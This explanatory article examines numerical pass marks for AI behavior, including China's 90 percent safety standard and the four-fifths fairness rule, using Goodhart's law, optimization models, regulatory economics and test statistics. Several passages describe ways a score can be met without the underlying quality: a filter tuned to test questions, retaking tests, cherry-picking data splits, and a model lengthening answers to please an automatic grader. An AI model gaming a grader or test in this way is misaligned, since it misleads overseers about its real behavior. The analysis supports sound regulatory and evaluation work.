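# Numerical Pass Marks for AI Behavior and What Developers Optimize to Meet Them

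## What a numerical pass mark for AI behavior is

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 1, 2025, requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to keep at least 90 percent of their models' sampled output free of 31 listed safety risks. These risks include incitement to subvert state power, age discrimination, infringement of intellectual property, and medical answers that grossly contradict common scientific knowledge.

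The 90 percent is a pass mark, a fixed value of a measured quantity that a system must reach to count as compliant. Regulators, courts and auditors have set such numbers for several kinds of AI behavior, including how evenly a tool treats men and women and how often a chatbot declines dangerous requests. Meta, the owner of Facebook, accepted one for its housing advertisements in a legal settlement. Each number is a proxy for something harder to measure, such as safety or fairness, and a developer who has to reach the number may or may not improve the quality it represents.

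### The five parts

A pass mark consists of a metric (the quantity measured), a test set (the cases used to measure it), a threshold, someone who does the measuring, and a consequence for failing.

The metric in the Chinese rule is the "qualified rate", the share of sampled outputs that contain none of the 31 risks. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000. Providers can test their own services, and government departments and outside evaluators can also use the standard as a reference. A service that scores below 90 percent is judged "non-compliant" in an assessment that supports the official filing and registration of AI services. The consequences for the company are less clear. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research group that published the English translation, says it is uncertain whether the standard's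 stricter measures can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions from the bank and 80 of its answers contain a listed risk. It scores 92 percent and passes. If the threshold were 95 percent, the same chatbot would fail. The result could also change if the threshold stayed at 90 percent but the metric counted refusals of innocent questions against the score. A refusal ordinarily contains none of the 31 risks, so a chatbot that reached 92 percent by refusing many questions could then fall below 90.

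The test set matters just as much. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of 17 types of risk and at least 20 on each of the other 14, for a minimum of 1,130. Whoever builds the bank chooses the subjects of the remaining 870, and easy questions there will raise any model's score. The standard provides for answers to be checked both by people and by technical means such as keyword filters. A human reader may catch a risky answer that a filter misses because it contains no forbidden word. Finally, if failing meant only an entry in a public register, a company might decide that the last few points were not worth the engineering time.

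Of the five parts, the threshold gets the most attention, but the measurer probably deserves more than it gets. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object to AI companies "grading their own homework". They want independent auditors to define the metrics and criteria themselves, rather than just validate an approach the company selected, and they want those criteria protected against gaming.

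### Numbers that are not pass marks

Several other kinds of number in AI policy look much like pass marks and work differently.

A duty to publish a number does not require the number to reach any particular value. If a law only required companies to post their qualified rate on their websites, a company with a rate of 60 percent would comply by posting that figure, though customers might punish it. The Chinese standard contains disclosure duties of this kind alongside its pass marks. A provider must tell users about the limitations of its service, and it meets that duty by disclosing them, however serious they are.

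Computing-power thresholds determine which developers a rule covers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a US executive order, which the next administration revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. These thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training, and models trained with equal amounts can behave quite differently. A developer who crosses one also takes on new duties, rather than fulfilling an existing duty as it would by reaching a pass mark.

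A capability threshold in a company's safety policy marks a level of ability that the company itself has chosen to treat as dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the "if-then commitments" in such policies, under which the company takes measures it fixed in advance if a model proves capable of a specified harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Staying below the threshold shows that a model lacks that capability, not that it behaves well.

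A leaderboard ranks models by score, so even the developer in first place gains from improving further. Under a 90 percent pass mark, moving from 89 to 90 makes a product compliant, but scoring above 90 earns nothing more from the regulator.

### What the metrics measure

Fairness rules for hiring tools usually start from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom a tool advances. Say that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so for the women it is

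0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

This is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool advanced 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fall below the threshold. The ratio doesn't depend on the total number of people who advance, so a tool that advances 5 of the men and 4 of the women also scores 0.8.

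A common metric for chatbots is the refusal rate, the share of a set of prompts that a model declines to answer. Whether a high rate is good depends on the prompts, so the Chinese standard sets a minimum of 95 percent for questions that a model should refuse and a maximum of 5 percent for questions that it should answer.

Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance on altered, unusual or hostile inputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a "jailbreak", in which a user words a request to get harmful text from a model against its developer's intentions. Nobody can try every wording, so a robustness score depends on which attacks the tester thought to include.

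An AI system is aligned, as the term is used here, if it pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Definitions differ, partly because, as the *Singapore Consensus* explains, a common one covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behavior, but scientists still largely don't understand what goals or values today's leading systems have, if any. In practice, research therefore concentrates on getting AI to behave as intended. This narrower notion suits testers because a test records behavior, but only during the test, while the definition used here also covers the times when there is no test. A tester can compute a refusal rate or an impact ratio directly from a system's outputs. Alignment has no such formula, so any pass mark for it has to use some other quantity as a stand-in.

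### Goodhart's law

Economists had problems with proxy measures well before AI developers did. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money as a manageable step toward controlling inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975, many of the relationships between money measures and income had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

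Charles Goodhart tells this story in *Goodhart's law* (2018). It led him, while he was an adviser at the Bank of England, to remark at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, says the law first appeared in his *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. Goodhart meant the line humorously, had only limited evidence for it, and did not expect people to take it seriously.

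People mostly quote Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* credits this form to Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the spread of audit through British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law a year earlier and Strathern with popularizing it. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's and more sweeping, because he described a tendency.

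Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four ways in which the collapse can come about. Their basic model is itself a pass mark. A regulator has a true goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*, so it picks a threshold *c* and permits any state *s* of the system for which

*M*(*s*) ≥ *c*

In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus noise, so anything that clears a high threshold tends to have done so partly by luck. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system to values so far from the usual ones that the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks that relationship, and in the adversarial variant, someone with different aims breaks it.

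Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as unavoidable, because no metric is exact. For example, if merit and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, systems that score 10 points above average are on average only 5 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the variant with a basketball team that drafts its players on height alone. It calls this variant the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores accordingly. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because behavior changes sharply and outside the range that anyone has observed.

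*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical AI example of the causal variant. In the example, informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader has learned to give long answers higher grades. Selecting for high grades then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial variant with a story from colonial India, which may be legend, in which the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill them and collect the reward.

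A developer facing a pass mark is in much the same position as the cobra breeders, even if it means no harm. The regulator has attached a reward to *M*. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the agent then looks for another cause of *M* that the regulator overlooked or assumed was constant, and acts on it. Under the 90 percent rule, that cause might be a filter that catches the phrasing typical of test questions.

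A target does not always ruin its measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends critically on the discrepancy between goal and measure, particularly on its tail, or how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. A regulator would need to know something about that tail to predict a pass mark's effect, and usually has little data on it.

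### The case for fixed numbers

The Chinese standard illustrates the good reasons to set a number anyway, because it places duties that have numbers next to others that don't.

The standard sets no figure for accuracy. Providers must use technical measures to reduce errors, and the assessor checks whether their technical plans include such measures. A chatbot that is often wrong can meet this requirement if its provider's plans include them. The standard also calls for a "reasonable" balance between domestic and foreign sources of training data. Two assessors could easily disagree about what is reasonable, and a company cannot find out beforehand which assessor it will get.

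The 90 percent rule is more predictable. A provider can draw 1,000 questions, count the bad answers and know roughly where it stands before it files. Enforcement also costs little, because once somebody has judged each answer, the inspector only has to count and needs no theory of how the model works. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible, and comparing a tally with a fixed value is easy to automate and reproduce. They also warn of the corresponding danger that auditing "devolves into a checkbox exercise".

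A fixed pass mark also leaves little room to excuse a failing score. A company that fails with an 87 can dispute the questions or the grading, but it cannot argue that 87 is close enough in spirit, and neither can a friendly official who would like to let it pass. The pass mark does much less to stop an official from ignoring how a company got a passing score. Goodhart warned that authorities that have set a target want to be able to report success, and may hold back when they see the regulated party manipulating the result. People quote this warning much less often than his law.

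According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the leading AI companies have set their capability thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, so the thresholds are fragmented. The paper proposes a procedure for translating the companies' differing language into "auditable quantitative floors", each with a description of the evidence an auditor would need. Common floors would let an outsider hold two companies to one standard, which is difficult while each describes danger in its own words. But comparing their scores would also require common tests. The Chinese standard sets the same threshold for everyone but lets companies use different question banks, which they must update at least once a month. So a model that scores 93 percent on one company's bank is not necessarily safer than a model that scores 91 percent on another's.

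## How a pass mark changes the developer's optimization problem

Training an AI system means adjusting it until some loss is as small as the developer can make it. The loss is a number that adds up whatever the developer wants to avoid, such as wrong predictions, unhelpful answers or high computing bills. With no rule in force, the developer looks for the state *s* of the system that has the smallest loss *L*(*s*). A pass mark leaves the loss as it was and forbids every state that scores below the threshold *c* on the metric *M*:

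minimize *L*(*s*) subject to *M*(*s*) ≥ *c*

The developer's optimization problem does not include the regulator's true goal. A developer that solves the problem perfectly will serve that goal only if the loss already included it or if raising the metric requires serving it.

### The price of a missing point

A standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the rule into a penalty. The developer minimizes

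*L*(*s*) + λ(*c* − *M*(*s*))

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price of zero or more for each point by which the system falls short. If the price is too low, the system still fails. If it is too high, the developer gives up more than the rule demands. At the right price, the best system satisfies a condition that mathematicians call complementary slackness:

λ(*c* − *M*(*s*)) = 0

At the developer's optimum, the Lagrange multiplier on the pass mark times the system's margin above it equals zero. So either the system scores exactly at the threshold, or the multiplier is zero and the developer does what it would have done without the rule.

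Suppose a chatbot developer subject to China's 90 percent rule would otherwise choose a qualified rate of 82 percent, and that choosing any other rate *M* adds (*M* − 82)² to the loss. The best choice that passes is 90, which adds 64. The multiplier is 16, the rate at which the loss is growing at 90. Raising the rate to 91 would add another 17 to the loss and bring no further regulatory benefit, so the developer stops at 90. If the developer would have chosen 93 without the rule, the multiplier would be zero and the rule would not affect its choice.

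Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, gave this technique a general form for fairness rules. Their method looks for the yes-or-no classifier with the fewest errors among those that keep differences between groups within set limits. It covers any rule that can be written as a linear inequality between group averages, including the four-fifths rule, which requires the lower selection rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher one.

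The method works as a game in which one player picks a classifier to minimize errors plus penalties, and the other sets the penalties. The penalty player's best reply is to put the whole penalty on the limit the classifier breaks most badly, or to set every penalty to zero if it breaks none. The two players take turns, and the average of their moves approaches the most accurate classifier that meets the limits on the training data. The learning algorithm needs no definition of fairness, since it receives only a list of which mistakes to weight more heavily than others. The solution may be a random mixture of classifiers, which helps when one classifier narrowly fails and the next passes with room to spare.

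Developers of language models can use the same mathematics. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score each candidate answer by its helpfulness minus λ times its harmfulness. They choose λ to keep average harmfulness within a fixed budget. If the most helpful answers would exceed the budget, the solution uses the whole budget, and λ acts as a "shadow price for harmfulness". If those answers fit within the budget, λ is zero and only helpfulness affects the score. Because the budget applies to the average, it also allows a few very harmful answers if enough harmless ones offset them.

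*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this kind of constraint as the standard one for training on human feedback with a safety limit. In practice, the search for the right penalty weight can be unstable because the model and the penalty overcorrect for each other. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update to reduce these swings.

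### Two ways from 0.70 to 0.80

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool advances 200 men and 140 women. The selection rates are 50 and 35 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.70 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

The employer can advance 20 more women to interviews, which raises their selection rate to 40 percent and the ratio to 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. Or it can reject 25 of the men it would have interviewed, without interviewing any more women. This lowers the men's rate to 43.75 percent, and the ratio is again 0.35 ÷ 0.4375 = 0.80. The second option is leveling down, which means closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off.

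Both tools score 0.80, so an employer that minimizes its loss picks whichever change adds less to that loss. Suppose the tool predicts that each extra woman's interview will cost the employer $60 more than it is worth, while each rejected man's interview would have been worth $30 more than it cost. Advancing more women costs 20 × $60 = $1,200 and rejecting men costs 25 × $30 = $750, so the employer levels down by rejecting men. If each rejected man's interview had been worth $60 more than it cost, leveling down would have cost $1,500 and the employer would have advanced the women. In the method of Agarwal and colleagues, the loss is the share of wrong predictions, so minimizing it means choosing the change that adds fewer mistakes.

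An employer limited to 340 interviews could interview 12 fewer men and 12 more women, for a total of 188 men and 152 women and a ratio of 0.81.

The ratio also doesn't depend on which women advance. Agarwal and colleagues discuss demographic parity, a stricter standard that requires equal selection rates. They note that a classifier can meet it while selecting accurately from one group and at random from another, as long as the rates match. The four-fifths rule allows this too. The employer could choose its 20 extra women by lot from those the tool had rejected, and the ratio would be the same as if it had chosen them by carefully rereading their applications.

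A regulator could forbid leveling down by adding a constraint, for example that no group's selection rate may fall. The developer would then choose the cheapest remaining option, which might be the lottery.

### Which developers change course

Three hypothetical chatbot developers have products with qualified rates of 60, 88 and 95 percent when the 90 percent rule takes effect. Raising the rate by one percentage point costs $500,000, and access to the market is worth $10 million to each company.

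The developer at 88 spends $1 million to reach 90 and stops there, apart from any margin it keeps in case of an unlucky test. The developer at 60 would have to spend $15 million to enter a market worth $10 million, so it withdraws or, if the regulator cannot keep it out, sells the product anyway and accepts the penalty. The developer at 95 already passes and doesn't need to do anything. The rule therefore raises the score of only one of the three developers, by two points.

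*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) models companies that each spend an amount *b* on compliance, and proves that each will either spend exactly enough to meet the regulator's threshold or submit nothing. If *b* is too small to reach the threshold, the regulator bars the product and the company loses *b*. If *b* is enough, the company earns the value of the market minus *b*, so spending more than the threshold requires only reduces its profit.

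No company in their model scores 95, because the model gives compliance no commercial value of its own. A real developer may score 95 because its customers pay for safety, and it will probably continue to do so. If it scores 95 out of caution that earns it nothing, the rule gives it an official figure for how much caution is enough, and it could build its next AI model to score 90 and save $2.5 million.

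### Effort moves toward what is measured

A pass mark can also affect qualities it does not measure. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem for employees with several tasks. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills to drill what the tests covered.

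In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a bonus for the tasks it can measure. Suppose the employer can measure one task well and another not at all. The best bonus per unit of measured effort is then

*B*₁ − *kB*₂

where *B*₁ is what another unit of measured effort is worth to the employer, *B*₂ is what another unit of unmeasured effort is worth, and *k* is the unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each unit of measured effort added. Let *B*₁ be 10 and *B*₂ be 8. If the worker drops half a unit, the best bonus is 6. If the worker drops a whole unit, it is only 2.

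The best bonus can also be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home-remodeling contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail are essential but impossible to measure, while the completion date is easy to check. Any bonus for finishing on time makes the contractor focus entirely on the date, so the homeowner is best off paying a fixed price. The proof assumes that the two tasks compete for the same attention, that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and that the contractor will willingly do some work without a bonus. When the tasks help each other instead, *k* in the formula is negative and the best bonus rises, reaching 14 at *k* = −0.5.

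Whether a pass mark harms an AI system's unmeasured qualities depends on whether improving them competes with raising the score. The Chinese standard sets a numerical pass mark for 31 safety risks but not for accuracy. If the same engineers and training runs must improve both, accuracy will probably get less attention than before. But if cleaning the training data removes false statements as well as risky ones, accuracy may improve along with the score.

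Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another, so that a strong incentive for the first worker does not distract the second. An AI company could similarly assign one team to the regulator's test and another to accuracy. This might protect the accuracy team's time, but both teams would still share a budget and change the same model.

### A minimum for one firm in a supply chain

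For many AI products, one company builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a use such as medical screening. A regulator concerned about medical screening might set a safety minimum for the specialist alone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that if this minimum is weak, it can make the final product less safe.

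In the simplest form of the model, the regulator announces the minimum and the two firms agree on how to split the revenue. The general-purpose developer then raises the product's safety from zero to some level, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The specialist raises it further, at a cost equal to the square of what it adds. The product earns revenue equal to its final level of safety. If either firm backs out, both get nothing.

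With an equal split and no regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.40. Final safety then falls from 0.50 to 0.40, because the general-purpose developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 with or without help. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist does all the safety work at a cost of 0.16, receives 0.20 in revenue and stays in the market because it still makes a small profit. The developer also receives 0.20 and has no costs, so it earns more than its earlier 0.1875.

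| Minimum | Safety added by the general-purpose developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a minimum that applies only to the specialist reduces safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower minimum has no effect, and a higher one improves safety unless it exceeds 2, in which case the firms abandon the product.

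In the model, minimums for both firms work much better, and even the firms prefer them to no regulation. Each firm would gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so unless the law enforces it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety whenever the general-purpose developer and the specialist both receive a share of the revenue. The range of minimums that lower safety is wider when the developer's share is larger. In an example where the firms choose the split that maximizes their joint profit, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49, but the developer's share of revenue rises to about 88 percent and the specialist's profit falls to zero.

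The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the investment, though according to the paper, higher powers should behave almost identically. It also assumes that revenue grows with safety, that the general-purpose developer moves first, and that the minimum applies only to the specialist. The minimum can backfire even without any gaming of the test, since the regulator in the model observes safety directly and without error.

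A newer model, in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), does not reproduce the backfiring effect. In it, one provider serves several competing firms, and each firm bargains with the provider over an access fee. The risk of accidents falls as the provider and the firms collect more data for safety training. A minimum safety level for either the provider or the firms leads to higher investment. Tsoy attributes the earlier backfiring result to simplified quadratic costs and the lack of a direct account of downstream competition and bargaining. His own model is also simplified, in that it covers lower-impact errors but not catastrophic ones and assumes that more safety training never makes the system less useful.

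Laufer and colleagues support their result with proofs and simulated games, not data on companies, so backfiring is more a risk to guard against than a forecast. In both models, a demanding minimum can raise safety and an excessive one can drive firms out of the market. For a regulator unsure which model is closer to the truth, including the general-purpose developer in the rule seems like a precaution with little downside.

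### Paying for more than the minimum

If developers stop at the threshold because they gain nothing by exceeding it, a regulator could reward them for going further. Bornstein and colleagues propose an auction in which each company's bid is the amount it spends on compliance. The regulator first rejects every model below the threshold. It then pairs the remaining models at random and rewards the developer of the more compliant model in each pair, for example with a tax credit or faster approval. The other model may still go on sale.

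A company's best spending in this auction is

*p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀<sup>*v*</sup> *F*(*z*) d*z*

where *p* is the price of reaching the threshold, *v* is what the premium is worth to the company, and *F*(*v*) is the share of competitors that value the premium less. For any company that values the premium at all, the result is above *p*. For example, put all values on a scale from 0 to 1, spread them evenly, and let the threshold cost 0.5. A company that values the premium at 0.2 then spends about 0.555, or 11 percent more than the minimum requires.

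The premium also brings in companies that would otherwise stay out. If access to the market is worth 0.47 to a company, it will not pay 0.5 to comply with a plain pass mark. In the auction, a premium worth 0.2 adds about 0.055 to its expected profit after the extra spending, which more than covers the 0.03 shortfall.

Bornstein and colleagues report gains of 20 percent in compliance and 15 percent in participation over a plain minimum. Both figures are calculated within the model and are the largest gains across a range of thresholds. When the threshold is very cheap or very expensive to reach, participation hardly differs between the two schemes. The 20 percent is extra spending on compliance, which doesn't necessarily make a product 20 percent safer.

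These results assume that greater compliance always costs more, that the regulator and the companies test on data from the same source, and that a single number captures compliance. Companies must also know how their competitors' valuations are distributed, though not any one competitor's valuation.

The paper tests the assumption that fairness improves as a developer spends more on data by training image classifiers to recognize gender in photographs of faces. As the share of minority-race faces in the training data rose from 5 to 50 percent, a measure of the gap in error rates between races fell from 22.55 to 9.38, which supports the assumption for this one task. A premium for high scores makes it more tempting for companies to evade the test, and the paper leaves to future work how a regulator would stop them.

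### Stopping at the mark or climbing a leaderboard

The lack of reward beyond a threshold can also be an advantage, because the pressure behind Goodhart's law eases once a developer has passed, whereas on a leaderboard it continues however high the developer scores.

The chatbot developer that would otherwise settle at 82 percent stops at 90 under the 90 percent rule. If it competed on a leaderboard instead, and each point brought in sales worth 30 on the same scale as the loss, it would keep raising its score until another point added 30 to the loss, which happens at 97. If competition raised the value of a point to 34, it would go to 99. The pass mark has the same effect as a leaderboard on which each point is worth 16 up to 90 and nothing after that.

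If the metric is a good guide to safety up to about 92 percent and a poor one beyond that, the pass mark keeps the developer in the range where the score is reliable. A leaderboard gives the developer a reason to go beyond that range, which risks the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The same difference arises with an automatic grader that favors long answers. A developer that needs a certain grade will lengthen its answers until it gets that grade, while one that needs the top grade has reason to keep lengthening them.

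This defense of pass marks is reasonable, but it depends on where the regulator sets the threshold. A pass mark of 99 percent would push the chatbot as far as the more competitive leaderboard does, and a regulator that raises the mark every year will eventually reach that level. Stopping early also doesn't help if the developer gets from 82 to 90 with a filter tuned to the test questions, because by the time the score reaches the mark, it no longer reflects how the chatbot behaves outside the test. Even at the threshold, the multiplier of 16 means that the developer would still gain by letting the chatbot's behavior slip back, so it will do so wherever the test can't detect it.

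An auction loses some of this protection because it rewards companies for outscoring each other. Rewarding higher scores is reasonable when the metric is close to the goal. Bornstein and colleagues compare their threshold to the US requirement that N95 respirators filter out at least 95 percent of airborne particles, and competition to filter more particles would probably produce better respirators. But if companies compete to refuse a larger share of dangerous prompts, they could easily produce chatbots that refuse harmless ones as well.

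## How much a passed test proves

A developer that aims for exactly the pass mark risks failing by chance, because a test contains only a sample of the questions the system will be asked in use. The score depends on which questions are in the sample as well as on the system's true rate, which is the share of all such questions it would get right.

### Luck on a 300-question test

Suppose a test consists of 300 random questions and the pass mark is 95 percent. A system needs 285 right answers, so it can afford 15 mistakes. If its true rate is 94 percent, it gets each question wrong with probability 0.06, and its chance of making 15 mistakes or fewer is

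∑<sub>*k* = 0 to 15</sub> (300 choose *k*) × 0.06<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.94<sup>300 − *k*</sup> ≈ 0.279

So a system that is not good enough passes a little more than one time in four. Replacing 0.06 with 0.04 in the same formula shows that a system with a true rate of 96 percent, which should pass, fails about 15 percent of the time.

| True rate | Chance of passing in one attempt | Chance of passing at least once in four attempts |
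|---|---|---|
| 92% | 3% | 11% |
| 94% | 28% | 73% |
| 95% | 57% | 97% |
| 96% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 96.6% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A developer that wants a 95 percent chance of passing on its first attempt needs a true rate of about 96.6 percent, a margin of 1.6 points above the mark. On a test of 3,000 questions, the margin would be only about 0.6 points, and the 94 percent system would pass about 1 percent of the time. With a short test, careful developers therefore have to exceed the quality the rule requires, while some systems that fall short of it still pass.

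The regulator can shift the risk by requiring a higher score. With a pass mark of 292 out of 300, a system with a true rate of 95 percent passes only 3 percent of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is above 95 percent. But the system at 96 percent now fails 85 percent of the time. Only a longer test reduces both kinds of mistake.

### Repeated attempts

If a developer can retake the test with fresh questions until it passes, the 94 percent system's chances improve quickly. It fails any one attempt with probability 0.721, so its chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts is

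1 − 0.721⁴ ≈ 0.73

With four attempts, the developer also no longer needs a safety margin, because a true rate of about 94.9 percent, just below the mark, gives a 95 percent chance of passing.

The strength of a pass as evidence depends on which systems developers submit. Suppose half of them have a true rate of 94 percent and the other half 96 percent. With one attempt each, about 25 percent of the systems that pass are substandard. With four attempts each, that share rises to 42 percent, close to the 50 percent the regulator would get by approving every system.

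A regulator can prevent this by pooling the results of all attempts instead of counting only the best one. Four attempts then become a single 1,200-question test, which the 94 percent system passes about 8 percent of the time. Pooling works only if the regulator knows about every attempt.

### Picking the winner on one test

A developer with only one official attempt can gain a similar advantage by building several models and submitting the one that does best on the test data. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes this problem in fairness testing. The name comes from "p-hacking", the practice of reanalyzing data until some result looks statistically significant.

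Black and her coauthors trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, adjusting each to approve similar shares of men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression, a simple and common type of model, was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points between approval rates for men and women, compared with about 10 for the other types. But on one split the gap was only 6.7 points, which made logistic regression look like the fairest of the four. On a German credit dataset, it was again the least fair on average, but its gap on the best split was only 0.8 points.

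A lender that had used only the lucky division could have chosen the worst type of model in good faith. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which choosing the best score also selects for luck. Black and colleagues recommend that developers report confidence intervals for fairness results, commit in advance to a testing procedure, and keep a record of every analysis they run. A regulator can use that record to judge whether a good score came from one test or was the best of fifty.

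Confidence intervals don't help if the people in the test differ from the people the system will serve. In a second experiment, the researchers trained and tested models on data from Boston's central county, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The difference for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points, and the fairest model in the first area was not the fairest in the second.

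### What a clean record supports

For serious harms, a regulator may want to see no failures, but a system with a perfect score can still fail sometimes. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of passing all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a test with no failures in *n* trials supports, with 95 percent confidence, only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

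This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting more than 30 operations without any complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use it when estimating the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials.

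A perfect score on 300 questions supports a failure rate below 1 percent, and a perfect score on 1,000 questions, the minimum sample under the Chinese standard, supports one below 0.3 percent. For a chatbot that answers 5 million prompts a day, 0.3 percent would be 15,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a failure rate of one in a million would still produce about one harmful output a day if it received a million queries daily.

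Even a test with many prompts can miss failures, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose from the same 1.6 percent to 64 percent. A test that used only the most likely answer and had a 98 percent pass mark would have passed both models and shown no difference between them. Harmful answers to many of these requests were still rare, so the 74 percent matters most where a determined user can keep asking.

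Developers can partly make up for small tests by forecasting. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. They measured how likely each test query was to produce the unwanted behavior, even if it had not done so yet, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to release a model but too coarse for deciding whether it meets a pass mark. The method also depends on real queries resembling the test queries.

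### What an average hides

A system that scores 97 percent may always fail the same 3 percent of questions, or it may fail any given question 3 percent of the time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for both problems with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

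The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question and calculated two scores. The first is the usual share of right answers on a single try. The second, a consistency score, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times. The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent on consistency, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Six of the 18 models would have met a 95 percent pass mark on the first score, but none on the second.

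Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model had an independent 97 percent chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right on only some tries. An engineer can reproduce the first kind of failure and work on it, but the second kind may not appear when the engineer checks and may still affect later users.

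The choice of variant can matter as much as the number of tries. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though the models almost always answered the other three correctly. A test with only one of those three would have missed the weakness.

These figures are not failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. People who tried the original questions, once each and without tools, got 91 percent right, but the researchers did not measure how consistent people are. The gap between a model's two scores is therefore more informative than either score alone.

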